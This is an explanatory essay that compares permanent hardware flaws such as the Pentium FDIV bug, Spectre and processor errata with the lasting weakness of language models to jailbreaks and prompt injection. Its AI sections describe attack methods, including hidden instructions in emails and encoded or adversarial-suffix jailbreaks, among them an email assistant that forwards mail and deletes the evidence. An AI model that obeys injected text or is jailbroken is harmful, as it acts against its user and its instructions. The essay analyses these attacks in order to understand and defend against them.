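# Unpatchable hardware flaws and what they teach about flaws in AI models

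## How a flaw becomes permanent in a chip or a model

An unpatchable hardware flaw is a mistake in a chip that the maker cannot correct once the chip leaves the factory. Well-known examples include the division error in Intel's 1994 Pentium processor, the flaws behind the Meltdown and Spectre attacks disclosed in 2018, and faults in the start-up code of several generations of iPhone. Usually only a new chip fixes the flaw completely, and makers rarely offer one, so the security field has about thirty years of experience living with such flaws.

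Large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have a flaw that is hard to fix. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers found that carefully chosen text could make a model act against its instructions. Britain's cybersecurity agency has since warned that LLMs may always have this weakness, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*. Whether the hardware field's practices can help depends first on what "permanent" means for a chip and for a model.

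Most software flaws can be fixed. SQL injection, for example, is an old and common bug in websites. A site asks for a username and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. An attacker types a name followed by a condition that is always true, the database runs the condition as part of the command, and the attacker gets in. Subdepth Tech's *Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the fix, which is to rewrite one line so that the command contains a placeholder and the username is sent to the database separately, as data. This works because the programmer can find the faulty line, is free to change it, and can infer from the new line that no username will run as a command. A flaw becomes permanent when any of these three conditions fails.

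### The layers of a computer

Engineers build computers in layers, and the lower layers are generally harder to change.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Transistors and wiring in the silicon | Nobody |
| Boot ROM | Read-only code that runs first at power-on | Nobody |
| Microcode | Low-level instructions inside the processor | The processor's maker, in part |
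| Firmware | Software stored on a device that controls its hardware | The device's maker, if the device accepts updates |
| Operating system | Windows, iOS, Linux and the like | Its developer, by update |
| Applications | The programs people use | Their developers, by update |

Boot ROM is fixed on purpose. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the factory writes this code into the chip during manufacturing, and that everything afterwards depends on it. The boot ROM holds a cryptographic key, which it uses to check that Apple signed the next program, the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Apple can replace the bootloader and the kernel at any time by signing new versions. Anyone who could rewrite the boot ROM could disable the first check and, with it, the whole chain of checks. Fixing the code prevents this, but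 it also means that Apple cannot rewrite the boot ROM.

Part of a processor's microcode can be changed. The processors in most PCs and servers accept some instructions that are too complex to carry out in one go, and microcode translates each of these into a series of simpler internal steps (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019, *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*). The translations are stored in read-only memory on the chip, but Intel has added a small rewritable memory beside it since 1995, and AMD has done so since 1999. When the maker finds an error, it publishes an update, which the computer's firmware or operating system loads into the chip at start-up. According to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, a reset generally clears the update, so the computer has to load it again each time. Intel has signed its updates since 1995 and AMD has strongly protected its own since 2011,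 which keeps outsiders from writing them.

Intel defines a processor as the silicon together with its microcode update, and regards a chip without the update as running outside its specification, according to *Microcode updates*, a page from the open-source firmware project coreboot. Newer machines are nearly impossible even to start with only the factory microcode.

Firmware, one layer up, is easier to change in principle than in practice. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that makers often install firmware permanently, so a device may get few or no updates in its lifetime. Makers routinely patch operating systems and applications, and they also put most workarounds for lower-level faults there.

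### The layers of an AI product

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the set of numbers that training produces, and the system is the model plus everything a company builds around it.

Those numbers are the weights. They start out more or less random. The developer's software runs the network on a piece of text, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds work in a similar way on examples or ratings of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* notes that a modern network contains billions of weights. Nobody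 writes them by hand, and no line in them is an instruction to refuse to help with weapons. Both the tendency to refuse and any gap in it come from a great many weights acting together.

The layers around the weights look more like ordinary software. The company deploying the model sets out the model's role and rules in a system prompt, a text that takes a few minutes to edit. The software appends the user's message to this text and feeds both to the model as one string, with no strict boundary between them, as *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) points out. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen requests or answers and block some of them. A provider can replace a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, which returned to service in July 2026 with new safety classifiers after a government-ordered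 shutdown, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

The outermost layer consists of tools and permissions: the code that lets a model send email, fetch web pages or run programs, and the rules about when it may. People call a model with such tools an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a design in which every tool call goes through a monitor, a conventional program that allows or denies it. A bug in the monitor can be fixed like a bug in any other conventional program.

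Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't change those copies. A hosted model runs only on the provider's servers, so the provider can replace its weights for every user at once. Because the provider can change every part of a hosted model, no layer of it corresponds to boot ROM, and it seems odd at first to call its flaws unpatchable.

The two attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt, typically written by the user, that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, also includes changes to the model's weights, which people who have a copy can make. (For phones, the same word means removing the maker's restrictions on software.) Prompt injection is usually an attack on the user by a third party, who places text in something the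 model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model then follows that text as if the user had written it. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of an email assistant that receives a message telling it to forward the user's three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence, and does so.

### Three meanings of "unpatchable"

A boot ROM flaw is permanent in the simplest sense: **the flawed part cannot change**. In June 2026 researchers published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. Affected devices will keep the flaw for as long as people use them, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain*, because no software update can change code that the factory burned into the silicon. Engineers may understand such a flaw completely and know how to correct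 the code, but they cannot write the correction to the chip.

**The maker of a processor with microcode can change the flawed part only within limits.** A microcode update comes with a short list of addresses in the read-only memory; the format that Koppe and colleagues worked out for older AMD chips has room for eight. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the replacement steps in the rewritable memory. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, studied electron-microscope images of an AMD K8 chip and found rewritable space for 32 units of microcode, less than one per cent of the 3,840 in the read-only memory. Those 32 units took up roughly as much silicon as 256 read-only ones. The K8 dates from 2003 and the figures for current chips will differ, but makers still have to trade space for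 flexibility.

Microcode updates have limits besides size. On these AMD chips, circuits decode the most common instructions directly, without using microcode, so an update cannot intercept them. Where an update does apply, its extra checks can slow the processor down. The update mechanism is also hardware and can itself be faulty, as it was on AMD's K7. A chip maker can therefore often repair a particular error, but sometimes can only switch off the feature that contains it.

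With trained weights, the difficulty is different because **the developer can change every number but cannot be sure that the change removes the flaw**. Musser and colleagues write that a patch may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, and may not be feasible at all. Testers also struggle to cover the range of possible inputs, so they may not learn what a repair has missed. A related study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly. Musser and colleagues expected companies to respond by leaving systems with known weaknesses online and putting more effort into limiting the damage.

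*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the doubt. It starts from the modest requirement that a model's decision to refuse a request or use a tool should depend on what the input means, not on how it is encoded. The model should treat a plain English request the same way when it is written in base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits, or when a string of meaningless characters is added to the end. But there are infinitely many such encodings and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest. In 2023, Zou and colleagues exploited this gap by finding meaningless endings that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

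The result rules out only a guarantee of perfection from training alone, so it is consistent with a model that resists all but one attack in a million. It also does not cover products in which a separate program decides which of the model's tool calls go ahead. Finite testing cannot certify ordinary software either, but the programmer with the SQL bug can read the corrected line and see that it holds for every input. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights that way. Developers therefore rely on trying known attacks, and, as Dongol remarks, such trials cannot show that no attack succeeds.

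### The comparison with Spectre

Spectre is the hardware flaw that writers on AI security cite most readily. Processors owe much of their speed to speculative execution, in which they run instructions before it is certain that the program needs them and discard the results if it does not. Spectre uses traces of the discarded work to steal secrets. Chip makers have issued a series of defences, and researchers have found ways past some of the later ones too, as Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes.

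In its strongest form, the analogy is that Spectre comes from what makes processors fast, and prompt injection comes from what makes language models useful, which is that the text they read changes what they do. An assistant that no email could influence would be safe from hostile emails, but it would be useless for handling ordinary ones. In both cases the maker can block individual attacks, but removing the whole class would mean giving up much of what customers are paying for. Ulaa's *The Spectre of AI*, a post by a browser vendor, says that "the vulnerability is the capability". Ulaa sells a product in this market, so the slogan deserves some caution, but the post gives a technical reason for it: a model takes in its user's instructions and a web page's hidden text in the same form, and processes both in the same way.

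Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made a more careful comparison between processors and AI agents in a personal post of June 2026 on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. A processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing instructions before it knows whether the prediction is right. An agent infers what its user wants and begins changing files and making network calls before it has confirmation. Both can undo the visible part of a mistake but still leave traces. A processor's mistake leaves changes in its fast internal memory, while an agent's may leave traces in the timing of its network requests or in a summary of the conversation on another company's server. An attacker can cause either one to make a mistake and then look for these traces. This claim is narrower than Ulaa's because it concerns leaks after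 an error and leaves open whether the error itself is avoidable.

Dongol, at the University of Surrey, states the comparison mathematically, using a definition of security from work on speculative execution. An agent that may follow hostile text corresponds to the speculating processor, and the same agent with a model that never follows such text corresponds to a processor that runs everything in order. The first agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the second would not. Dongol finds that the comparison holds except for where a barrier against leaks has to go.

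Others have argued, without mentioning Spectre, that a model's flaw can come from the same property that makes it useful. In his 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier calls the influence of data on an LLM's behaviour "a feature, not a bug", and also the source of prompt injection. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, made a similar point about the Fable 5 jailbreak, in which the prompts asked the model to fix faulty code. She held that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

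The permanence of the flaw is less settled than the slogan suggests. Schneier's precedent is the American telephone network of the 1960s, where callers could make free calls by whistling a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the network carried its commands on the same line as the voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, with limited success, until a redesign in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel and ended the trick permanently. Schneier sees no way to do the same for today's LLMs but expects someone to find one eventually. Similarly, Sethumadhavan observes that principled solutions to Spectre exist, but this class of flaw survives because they would slow processors down, complicate their design and require rival companies to coordinate.

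## The Pentium division bug and the choice to replace or keep faulty chips

A redesign doesn't fix chips already sold, so the maker has to either replace them or leave customers with the flaw. Intel faced that choice in late 1994, when customers learned that its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Engineers call the flaw the FDIV bug, after the Pentium's division instruction. Intel first offered new chips only to people who could show that they needed them, but within six weeks it was offering them to anyone who asked.

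### A table with missing entries

The 486, the Pentium's predecessor, divided by working out the answer one binary digit at a time, much as schoolchildren do long division. The Pentium was about twice as fast because it used a method called SRT division in base four, which gave it two binary digits per step. At each step, the chip picks the next digit of the answer from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, multiplies the divisor by that digit, subtracts the product, and multiplies the remainder by four. If it picks a digit slightly too high, it can correct for that with a negative digit at the next step. The choice therefore only has to be roughly right, so the chip can read it from a table.

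Ken Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, reconstructed the Pentium's division lookup table by tracing its transistors under a microscope. The table has 2,048 cells, and the chip selects one using a few leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder. Five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0.

One wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. The method works only if the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor. When the remainder is exactly at that limit and the chip picks 2, it subtracts twice the divisor, which leaves 2/3 of it. Multiplying by four gives 8/3 again, so the process can continue. If the chip picks 0, it subtracts nothing, and multiplying by four gives 32/3, which is over the limit. Later digits cannot make up the difference, because even if they were all 2s, they would add only 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, or 2/3 of a unit in the place where the chip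 has lost two.

Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, found the standard demonstration of the bug. The correct value of 4195835 / 3145727 is 1.333820449…, but a flawed Pentium gave 1.333739068…, which is wrong from the fifth significant digit on. Multiplying the answer by 3145727 should give back 4195835, but the flawed chip returned 4195579, which is 256 too low. The divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, so in binary it is a 1 and a 0 followed by twenty 1s. All the divisors that can trigger the bug contain a long run of 1s.

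In its white paper of November 1994, Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when it loaded the table into the chip's circuits. Shirriff doubts this. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of which do no harm because the chip never reaches them. To save time, the Pentium shortens the remainder before looking it up, so it sometimes lands one cell below the right one. The designers had to move some of the boundaries between regions of the table to allow for this. Shirriff concludes that they also moved the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was, and so cut off all 16 cells. The missing cells lie along that boundary, a pattern that a copying slip would be unlikely to produce. The mistake also explains why testing did not help, since the Pentium's test circuit checked whether the table held the values its designers intended, which it did.

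Intel corrected the bug by filling every unused cell in the table with a 2, which removed the jagged boundary and made the circuit about a third smaller. But the table was part of the silicon, and even the Pentium's microcode was in read-only memory, so customers could get the correction only in a new chip.

### From a mathematician's error to a replacement offer

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Lynchburg, Virginia, was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recounts that on 4 October 1994 the totals from a Pentium and a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the error to one operation, 1/824633702441, then ruled out other causes one at a time. The error also appeared in a second programming language and in a spreadsheet, which ruled out the compiler. It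 appeared on two more Pentiums, one of them a display model in an office supply shop, but not on a 486 with the same type of data bus.

Nicely called Intel's technical support on 24 October and, after six days without a real answer, emailed about a dozen people and magazines. One recipient forwarded the message, someone else posted it on an online forum, and the trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* ran the story on 7 November. Intel's testers had already found the flaw by that summer, and the company had corrected the design for future chips without telling customers. An Intel manager acknowledged this to Nicely on 2 November, and two corrected chips arrived the next day.

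Other customers had to persuade Intel to replace their chips. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap's December 1994 article in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, says that callers who said they did heavy floating-point work (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) got a new chip against a $400 deposit. Intel's staff tried to talk the others out of it, for instance by saying that opening a computer to swap the processor was more likely to break it than the bug was. Gwennap considered a full recall impractical because replacing the 4 to 5 million chips sold, at about $150 each to make and $100 to ship and fit, would cost over $1 billion. The limited scheme would probably cost less than $10 million.

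CNN picked up the story in late November, and on 12 December IBM announced it was halting shipments of Pentium computers. On 20 December Intel (1994) promised a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time during the computer's life. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, still called the flaw "an extremely minor technical problem", but apologised for a policy that had struck some people as arrogant. Grove told reporters that Intel had changed its mind because customers were still unhappy, according to The Moscow Times' *Intel Offers to Replace Chip*.

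The offer turned out much cheaper than Gwennap's estimate. Intel's *1994* annual report gives a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing chips and writing off flawed stock. Hill's *Computers* (1995), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that about half of that was for an estimated 1.5 million chips Intel had not yet sold. By April 1995 owners had returned perhaps half a million chips, less than 10 per cent of those in use. Big companies were sending back roughly a quarter of theirs, and consumers 3 per cent at most. In January, Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1995) had predicted 1.5 million returns and 500,000 scrapped chips, almost the reverse. It seems that most owners wanted to know they could get a new chip, but did not bother to get one once they knew.

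### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

IBM justified its halt with a study of how often the flaw would affect an ordinary spreadsheet user. IBM estimated once every 24 days, while Intel estimated once every 27,000 years. Each estimate depends on the chance that a single division goes wrong and the number of divisions the user does in a day.

Intel assumed that the numbers people divide are random, with every pattern of bits equally likely. On that assumption about one division in 9 billion goes wrong, a rate that Intel checked with more than a trillion test cases. It assumed 1,000 divisions a day. Nine billion divided by 1,000 is 9 million days, or about 25,000 years. (Intel's published figure is a little higher than these rounded inputs give, but nothing in the dispute depends on the difference.)

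IBM Research (1994) replaced both numbers. It objected to the error rate because people usually divide numbers like prices and percentages rather than random patterns of bits, and simple sums on prices and percentages often produce dangerous divisors. For example, a computer working in binary calculates 4.1 − 1.1 as a number very slightly different from 3, with a long run of 1s in its binary form. From simulations of sums like this, IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous, and that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger an error. Together, these rates give one bad division in 100 million.

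IBM estimated the number of divisions from the chip's speed. A 90-megahertz Pentium does about 75 million operations a second. If one in 16,000 operations is a division, the chip does about 4,700 divisions a second, and a user whose spreadsheet calculates for 15 minutes a day does 4.2 million divisions a day. At one error in 100 million divisions, that user would get an error about every 24 days.

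Swapping the inputs between the two estimates shows which one matters more:

| Chance of error per division | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | about 25,000 years | about 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | about 270 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of daily divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. The estimate of divisions therefore accounts for most of the gap, and it was the weaker half of IBM's case. The bug always gives the same wrong answer to the same division, so repeating a division adds no new risk. Gwennap pointed out that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats earlier divisions, because only a few entries have changed. Most spreadsheets also finished recalculating in a fraction of a second. To reach IBM's figure, a user would need to do millions of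 different divisions every day.

IBM's claim about the error rate was better supported, although Gwennap thought one in 100 million was an extreme upper limit because IBM had left out the whole numbers that make up much of everyday arithmetic. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist there, found rates ranging from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs. That range is too wide for any single figure to describe the typical user. In a mathematical study of the bug, Edelman (1997) thought that evaluating the risk to users might well be infeasible.

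Experience favoured Intel, as Nicely notes that roughly a million people had used Pentiums over more than a year without anyone else noticing the error. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the chip gives no warning when it is wrong and most of the errors are tiny. In an example IBM built to show the danger, an annual income of $43,690.67 came out as $43,690.53. Nicely's workplace ran a better test. It left flawed processors in two public computers and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error caused by the flaw without using a program contrived to produce one. Nobody collected the reward in five years. With the heavy use IBM assumed, each machine would have made about 75 errors in that time.

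IBM also had a commercial reason to be pessimistic, since it made a rival processor, the PowerPC, and Intel had an even plainer reason to be optimistic. Even if errors were as rare on average as Intel said, customers still had reason to worry. In *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, a December 1994 editorial, Slater accepted Intel's figure for the sake of argument and calculated that among 270,000 heavy spreadsheet users, ten a year would still get a wrong answer, with no way to know in advance who they would be. Anyone could, however, type Coe's division into a spreadsheet and watch their own computer get it wrong. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested to Shirriff that this was why the outcry grew so large.

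### When makers replace hardware

Intel and its rival AMD have since made the same choice several times, with different results.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What the maker did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium FDIV, 1994 | Rare errors in division | Replaced chips on request | $475 million charge |
| Pentium F00F, 1997 | One invalid instruction froze the computer | Published a workaround for operating systems | No chips to replace |
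| AMD Phenom TLB, 2007 | Rare crashes or corrupted data | Issued a firmware workaround, then sold corrected chips | About 10 per cent of speed, for users of the workaround |
| Intel Cougar Point, 2011 | Some disk connections could wear out | Recalled and replaced the part | About $700 million, plus $300 million in lost sales, by Intel's estimate |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Programs could read secret data | Issued microcode updates alongside operating-system changes | Some speed, depending on the work |
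| Intel Raptor Lake, 2024 | Excess voltage damaged processors | Issued microcode updates and extended warranties by two years | Replacements for damaged chips |

In most of the table's cases, makers replaced a chip only when it had no workaround. FDIV is an exception, because Intel replaced the chips even though a workaround existed. A program could check each divisor for the dangerous pattern and, where it appeared, multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This moves the divisor away from the pattern without changing the answer. Gwennap put the slowdown at less than 5 per cent and Nicely at perhaps 20 per cent. But each developer had to add the check to its own programs and rebuild them, and each customer had to get the new versions. People with older programs could only switch off the floating-point circuits, which could make their computers five or ten times slower.

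The F00F bug needed a change only in the operating system. It is named after the first two bytes of an invalid instruction, written in base 16. A Pentium that tried to run this instruction locked its connection to memory and then could not fetch the code for handling the error, so it froze until someone restarted it. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, explained that any user of a shared computer could freeze it this way. Within a week of the discovery, Intel announced a workaround that almost any operating system could adopt and that protected every program on the machine. Intel replaced no chips. So whether a workaround exists seems to matter less than whether it can be applied in a layer beneath all the programs.

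AMD's workaround for the Phenom was also below the level of the programs, in the firmware. The flaw was in how the processor handled its TLB, a small store of recently used memory addresses. AMD held back most of the server chips with the same flaw, but desktop customers had to choose between a slower computer and a small risk of crashes. AMD did not recall the old chips even after it had corrected ones to sell in the spring of 2008.

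No update could have fixed the Cougar Point chips, which linked a new generation of Intel processors to disks and other devices, because a badly designed transistor in them could degrade with use. For Intel's Raptor Lake processors, updates were a partial fix. Microcode updates stopped the processors from requesting too much voltage, which protected healthy chips but could not undo damage. Chips that had already become unstable had to be replaced, which Intel did under warranty.

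Wrong results harm customers without any attacker, which could make them a stronger reason for replacement than a security flaw, but they have not always led to replacement. Intel replaced chips with the FDIV bug, while the Phenom bug could corrupt data and led to no recall. Neither of the security flaws in the table led to replacements, but both had workarounds below the level of applications, so these cases cannot show whether the chips were kept because the flaws only affected security or because workarounds existed. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors made mistakes in 32-bit multiplication, and Intel stamped them "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them to customers whose software never used that operation.

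The number of faulty chips in use only partly explains whether a company replaced them. FDIV affected about 5.5 million computers and Cougar Point several million chips, and Intel offered replacements for both. AMD had sold far fewer Phenoms and did not recall them. Meltdown and Spectre affected most of the processors that Intel had sold over two decades, and Intel declined to recall any. A recall that large would have been ruinous, but Intel also had no replacements to offer. It had sample quantities of a corrected Pentium in November 1994 and a corrected Cougar Point within weeks in 2011, but in January 2018 it had no processor of comparable speed without the flaws.

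The FDIV case is the best evidence that public pressure can lead a company to replace faulty chips. Nothing technical changed between 7 November and 20 December 1994. The flaw was the same, the corrected chip already existed, and Intel still believed its estimate that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. But during those weeks IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, newspapers and television took up the story, and thousands of customers telephoned Intel. Microprocessor Report concluded that the issue was "image, not statistics". Public pressure does not explain the Cougar Point case, because Intel announced that flaw itself, about three weeks after the first computers with the part went on sale. In 2018 there was plenty of publicity, but there was no sound chip for customers to demand.

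These six cases are famous, and less publicized ones might differ. In all six, the maker replaced hardware only when it had a part without the flaw to offer and could not fix the problem in a layer below the applications. In 1994, Intel could still argue that the Pentium flaw hardly mattered, and it was public pressure that led it to replace the chips.

Nicely thought replacing the chips was a waste, since probably fewer than 1 per cent of users would ever encounter the error. He also worried that it would lead customers to expect a new chip for every flaw, which would raise prices and give makers more reason to keep flaws secret. But in 1995 Intel published a list of the Pentium's 21 known errata, including the division bug.

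## Processor errata and microcode updates

Processor makers now routinely publish lists of errata like the one Intel published for the Pentium. An erratum is a documented way in which a shipped processor departs from its specification, and Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) noted that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of them. The maker often knows about dozens before the processor goes on sale. According to the revision history in Intel (2024), the 13th-generation Core processors had 34 errata in October 2022, the month they went on sale. Intel's *Specification Update* (2026) for the newer Core Series 3 listed errata numbered up to 33 in its first edition, in April 2026, and added four more by July.

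Better testing would catch more of these errors, but probably not all. Test engineers measure coverage, the share of a design that their tests have exercised. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on using language models to speed up processor testing, points out that even coverage near 100 per cent does not guarantee a correct chip, because many bugs appear only after an unusual sequence of events. *RemembERR* (2022) is a database that researchers at ETH Zürich built from the errata of Intel Core and AMD processors since 2008. In 49 per cent of those errata, at least two different kinds of trigger have to coincide, such as a change of power state and a write to a configuration register. A test suite that tried 1,000 conditions one at a time would test none of the roughly 500,000 possible pairs.

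### Reading an errata sheet

Intel gives each erratum a number, a title and four fields. "Problem" describes the conditions and what the chip does wrong, "implication" the effect on users, "workaround" any way to avoid it, and "status" whether Intel has fixed it. These examples come from the sheet for the 12th-generation Core processors in Intel (2025):

| Number | Problem | Implication | Workaround | Status |
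|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL045 | Some USB ports may send 15 pulses where the USB standard requires 16 | None known in use, since the other device needs only 2; may fail a compliance test | None identified | No Fix |
| ADL002 | The processor may lose a debugging signal after certain instructions | Debugging software may fail | Programs should follow those instructions with a particular write | No Fix |
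| ADL051 | The graphics circuits may hang when a feature called Async Compute is on | Demanding games may freeze | A driver update can turn the feature off | No Fix |
| ADL064 | One thread may not see the data another has just stored | Unpredictable behaviour or a freeze, seen only in artificial tests | The BIOS can contain one | Fixed |

Intel marks an erratum "Fixed" if it has been repaired in hardware, software or firmware (such as the BIOS, which starts a PC), so the faulty circuit may still be in the chip. "No Fix" means that Intel has no plans to fix the erratum, although customers may still have a workaround, as they do for ADL051. Anyone designing hardware or software for a given stepping, or revision of the silicon, must assume that every chip of that stepping has all the errata documented for it.

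Most errata stay unfixed. By August 2025, Intel's errata list for its 12th-generation Core chips had 82 numbered entries. Intel had withdrawn three and marked 61 of the remaining 79 (77 per cent) "No Fix". For the 13th and 14th generations, the figure was 57 of 81 (70 per cent), according to Faisal's *Intel Lists Hyper-Threading Bug in 12th to 14th Gen Core Chips* (2026).

Intel seems to choose which errata to fix mainly by how much harm they could do. Of the 18 it had fixed in the 12th generation, most could freeze a computer, stop it from waking or give it wrong data. Many of the other 61 affect only debugging tools, performance counters or the order in which the processor reports two errors. A few, such as ADL007, can also freeze the computer, but Intel has seen ADL007 only in artificial tests.

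The figures from *RemembERR* cover a longer period and both makers, but they measure the share of errata for which the makers had suggested no workaround. Up to 2022, that share was 35.9 per cent for Intel and 28.1 per cent for AMD. These figures do not give the share left unfixed, because an erratum with a workaround can remain in the silicon.

In the same project, researchers removed duplicates from 2,057 entries in Intel's sheets, leaving 743 different bugs, some of which lasted through 11 generations. For example, the processor may save a wrong address in two operating modes meant for very old software. Intel lists this flaw as ADL001 in the 12th generation and RPL002 in the 13th. Intel has never observed it affecting commercial software, so correcting it would mean changing and retesting a working design for little benefit.

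### The Hyper-Threading erratum of November 2026

Customers may learn little from an errata sheet, as a recent entry shows. In November 2026 Intel added an erratum titled "Unexpected System Software Behavior on Systems With Intel Hyper-Threading Technology Enabled". Hyper-Threading lets one processor core run two streams of instructions, called threads, by sharing its circuits between them. Sozinov's *Intel finds Hyper-Threading bug affecting multiple Core CPU generations* lists the erratum as ADL095 for 12th generation Core processors, RPL081 for the 13th and 14th generations, and MTL085 for the Meteor Lake laptop family.

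With this erratum, one thread may run late because of slow instructions on the other thread and "certain microarchitectural conditions", meaning some internal state of the core. System software may then not behave as expected. Intel says only that the BIOS may be able to mitigate the erratum, and lists its status as "No Fix" for every affected line. Intel does not name the instructions or say how long the delays last or how often they occur.

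The vagueness may come partly from the specification. A processor's manual defines the result of each instruction precisely but generally sets no limit on how long it may take, so a wrong quotient is easier to recognise as an error than a delay. Two threads that share a core always slow each other down somewhat, as Sozinov notes, but Intel judged this delay bad enough to list as an erratum.

Owners can avoid the erratum by turning Hyper-Threading off. TechPowerUp's *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned* calls this the best approach, although Intel does not list it as a workaround. Faisal advises against rushing to do it, which is the better advice for most people because Intel has issued no security advisory, nobody has reported lost data, and turning the feature off can make a processor much slower. One reader in LWN's *Comments on "This week's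 hardware vulnerabilities"* (2019), a discussion on a Linux news site, put the loss at 40 per cent of speed for their own work. Another ran scientific programs that gained nothing from Hyper-Threading, and someone in that position could turn it off without losing speed.

### How a microcode update works

Intel usually fixes errata after sale with a microcode update, which reaches the processor in four steps:

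1. Intel writes the replacement steps and puts them in a file with a revision number and the identification numbers of the processors it fits. The largest 12th-generation desktop chip, for instance, has the number 90672 in base 16. Intel then signs the file cryptographically.
2. Computer makers include the file in a new BIOS, and the developers of Windows and Linux distribute it with their own updates.
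3. Early in every start-up, the BIOS reads the processor's identification number, finds the matching file and gives the processor its location in memory. The operating system can do this again later if it has a newer revision.
4. The processor checks the signature and confirms that the file is meant for it. It then copies the contents into its rewritable memory and begins redirecting the listed addresses to the replacement steps.

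Intel regularly publishes microcode updates. Its 10 February release (*Release Notes*, 2026) combined security updates with fixes of ordinary errata for 10th to 14th generation Core processors and some server chips. It also revised a security fix that Intel had first published 18 months earlier.

A finished update still has to reach the customer's machine. In 2017 Mark Shinwell, a developer of the OCaml programming language, contacted the Linux distribution Debian about programs that behaved strangely on Intel chips. The Register's *Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake CPUs have nasty hyper-threading bug* (2017) reports that Intel had already documented the cause and corrected it in microcode. The bug appeared when both threads on a core were active and a program used certain small registers together with the larger registers that contain them. Debian could give some owners the update directly,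 but it told others to ask their computer's manufacturer for a new BIOS and to turn Hyper-Threading off until they had it.

Security fixes can take as long. ETH Zürich researchers reported a flaw to Intel in June 2024 and learned that the company had already found it and fixed it in microcode, according to the trade news site SC Media. When the researchers wrote their paper, the fix was still missing from the software repositories of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

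Microcode also cannot reach every circuit. Some instructions bypass it, and many errata are outside the processor's cores. The USB port that sends 15 pulses has its own controller, and another 12th-generation erratum, ADL058, is an electrical fault, an unsteady memory clock. Intel's update files can also carry code for the chip's power controller, and Intel used such code to correct the voltage in its Raptor Lake processors. In Intel's tests, any slowdown from one of those updates was within the normal variation between runs.

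### Switching a feature off

Sometimes the maker cannot repair a faulty circuit but can stop the processor from using it. Engineers give a new circuit an off switch, usually one bit in a control register, so that a fault in it need not make the whole chip unusable. The BIOS, the operating system or a microcode update can set the bit. The processor then does the same work in an older or slower way, or reports that it lacks the feature.

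Designers of Arm processors, which most phones use, also rely on control bits. Arm's *errata framework* (2022) sets out a plan to combine Arm's processor workarounds into one system in the start-up firmware, with shared code for setting the bits. Firmware applies the workarounds each time the device starts, much as a PC loads its microcode.

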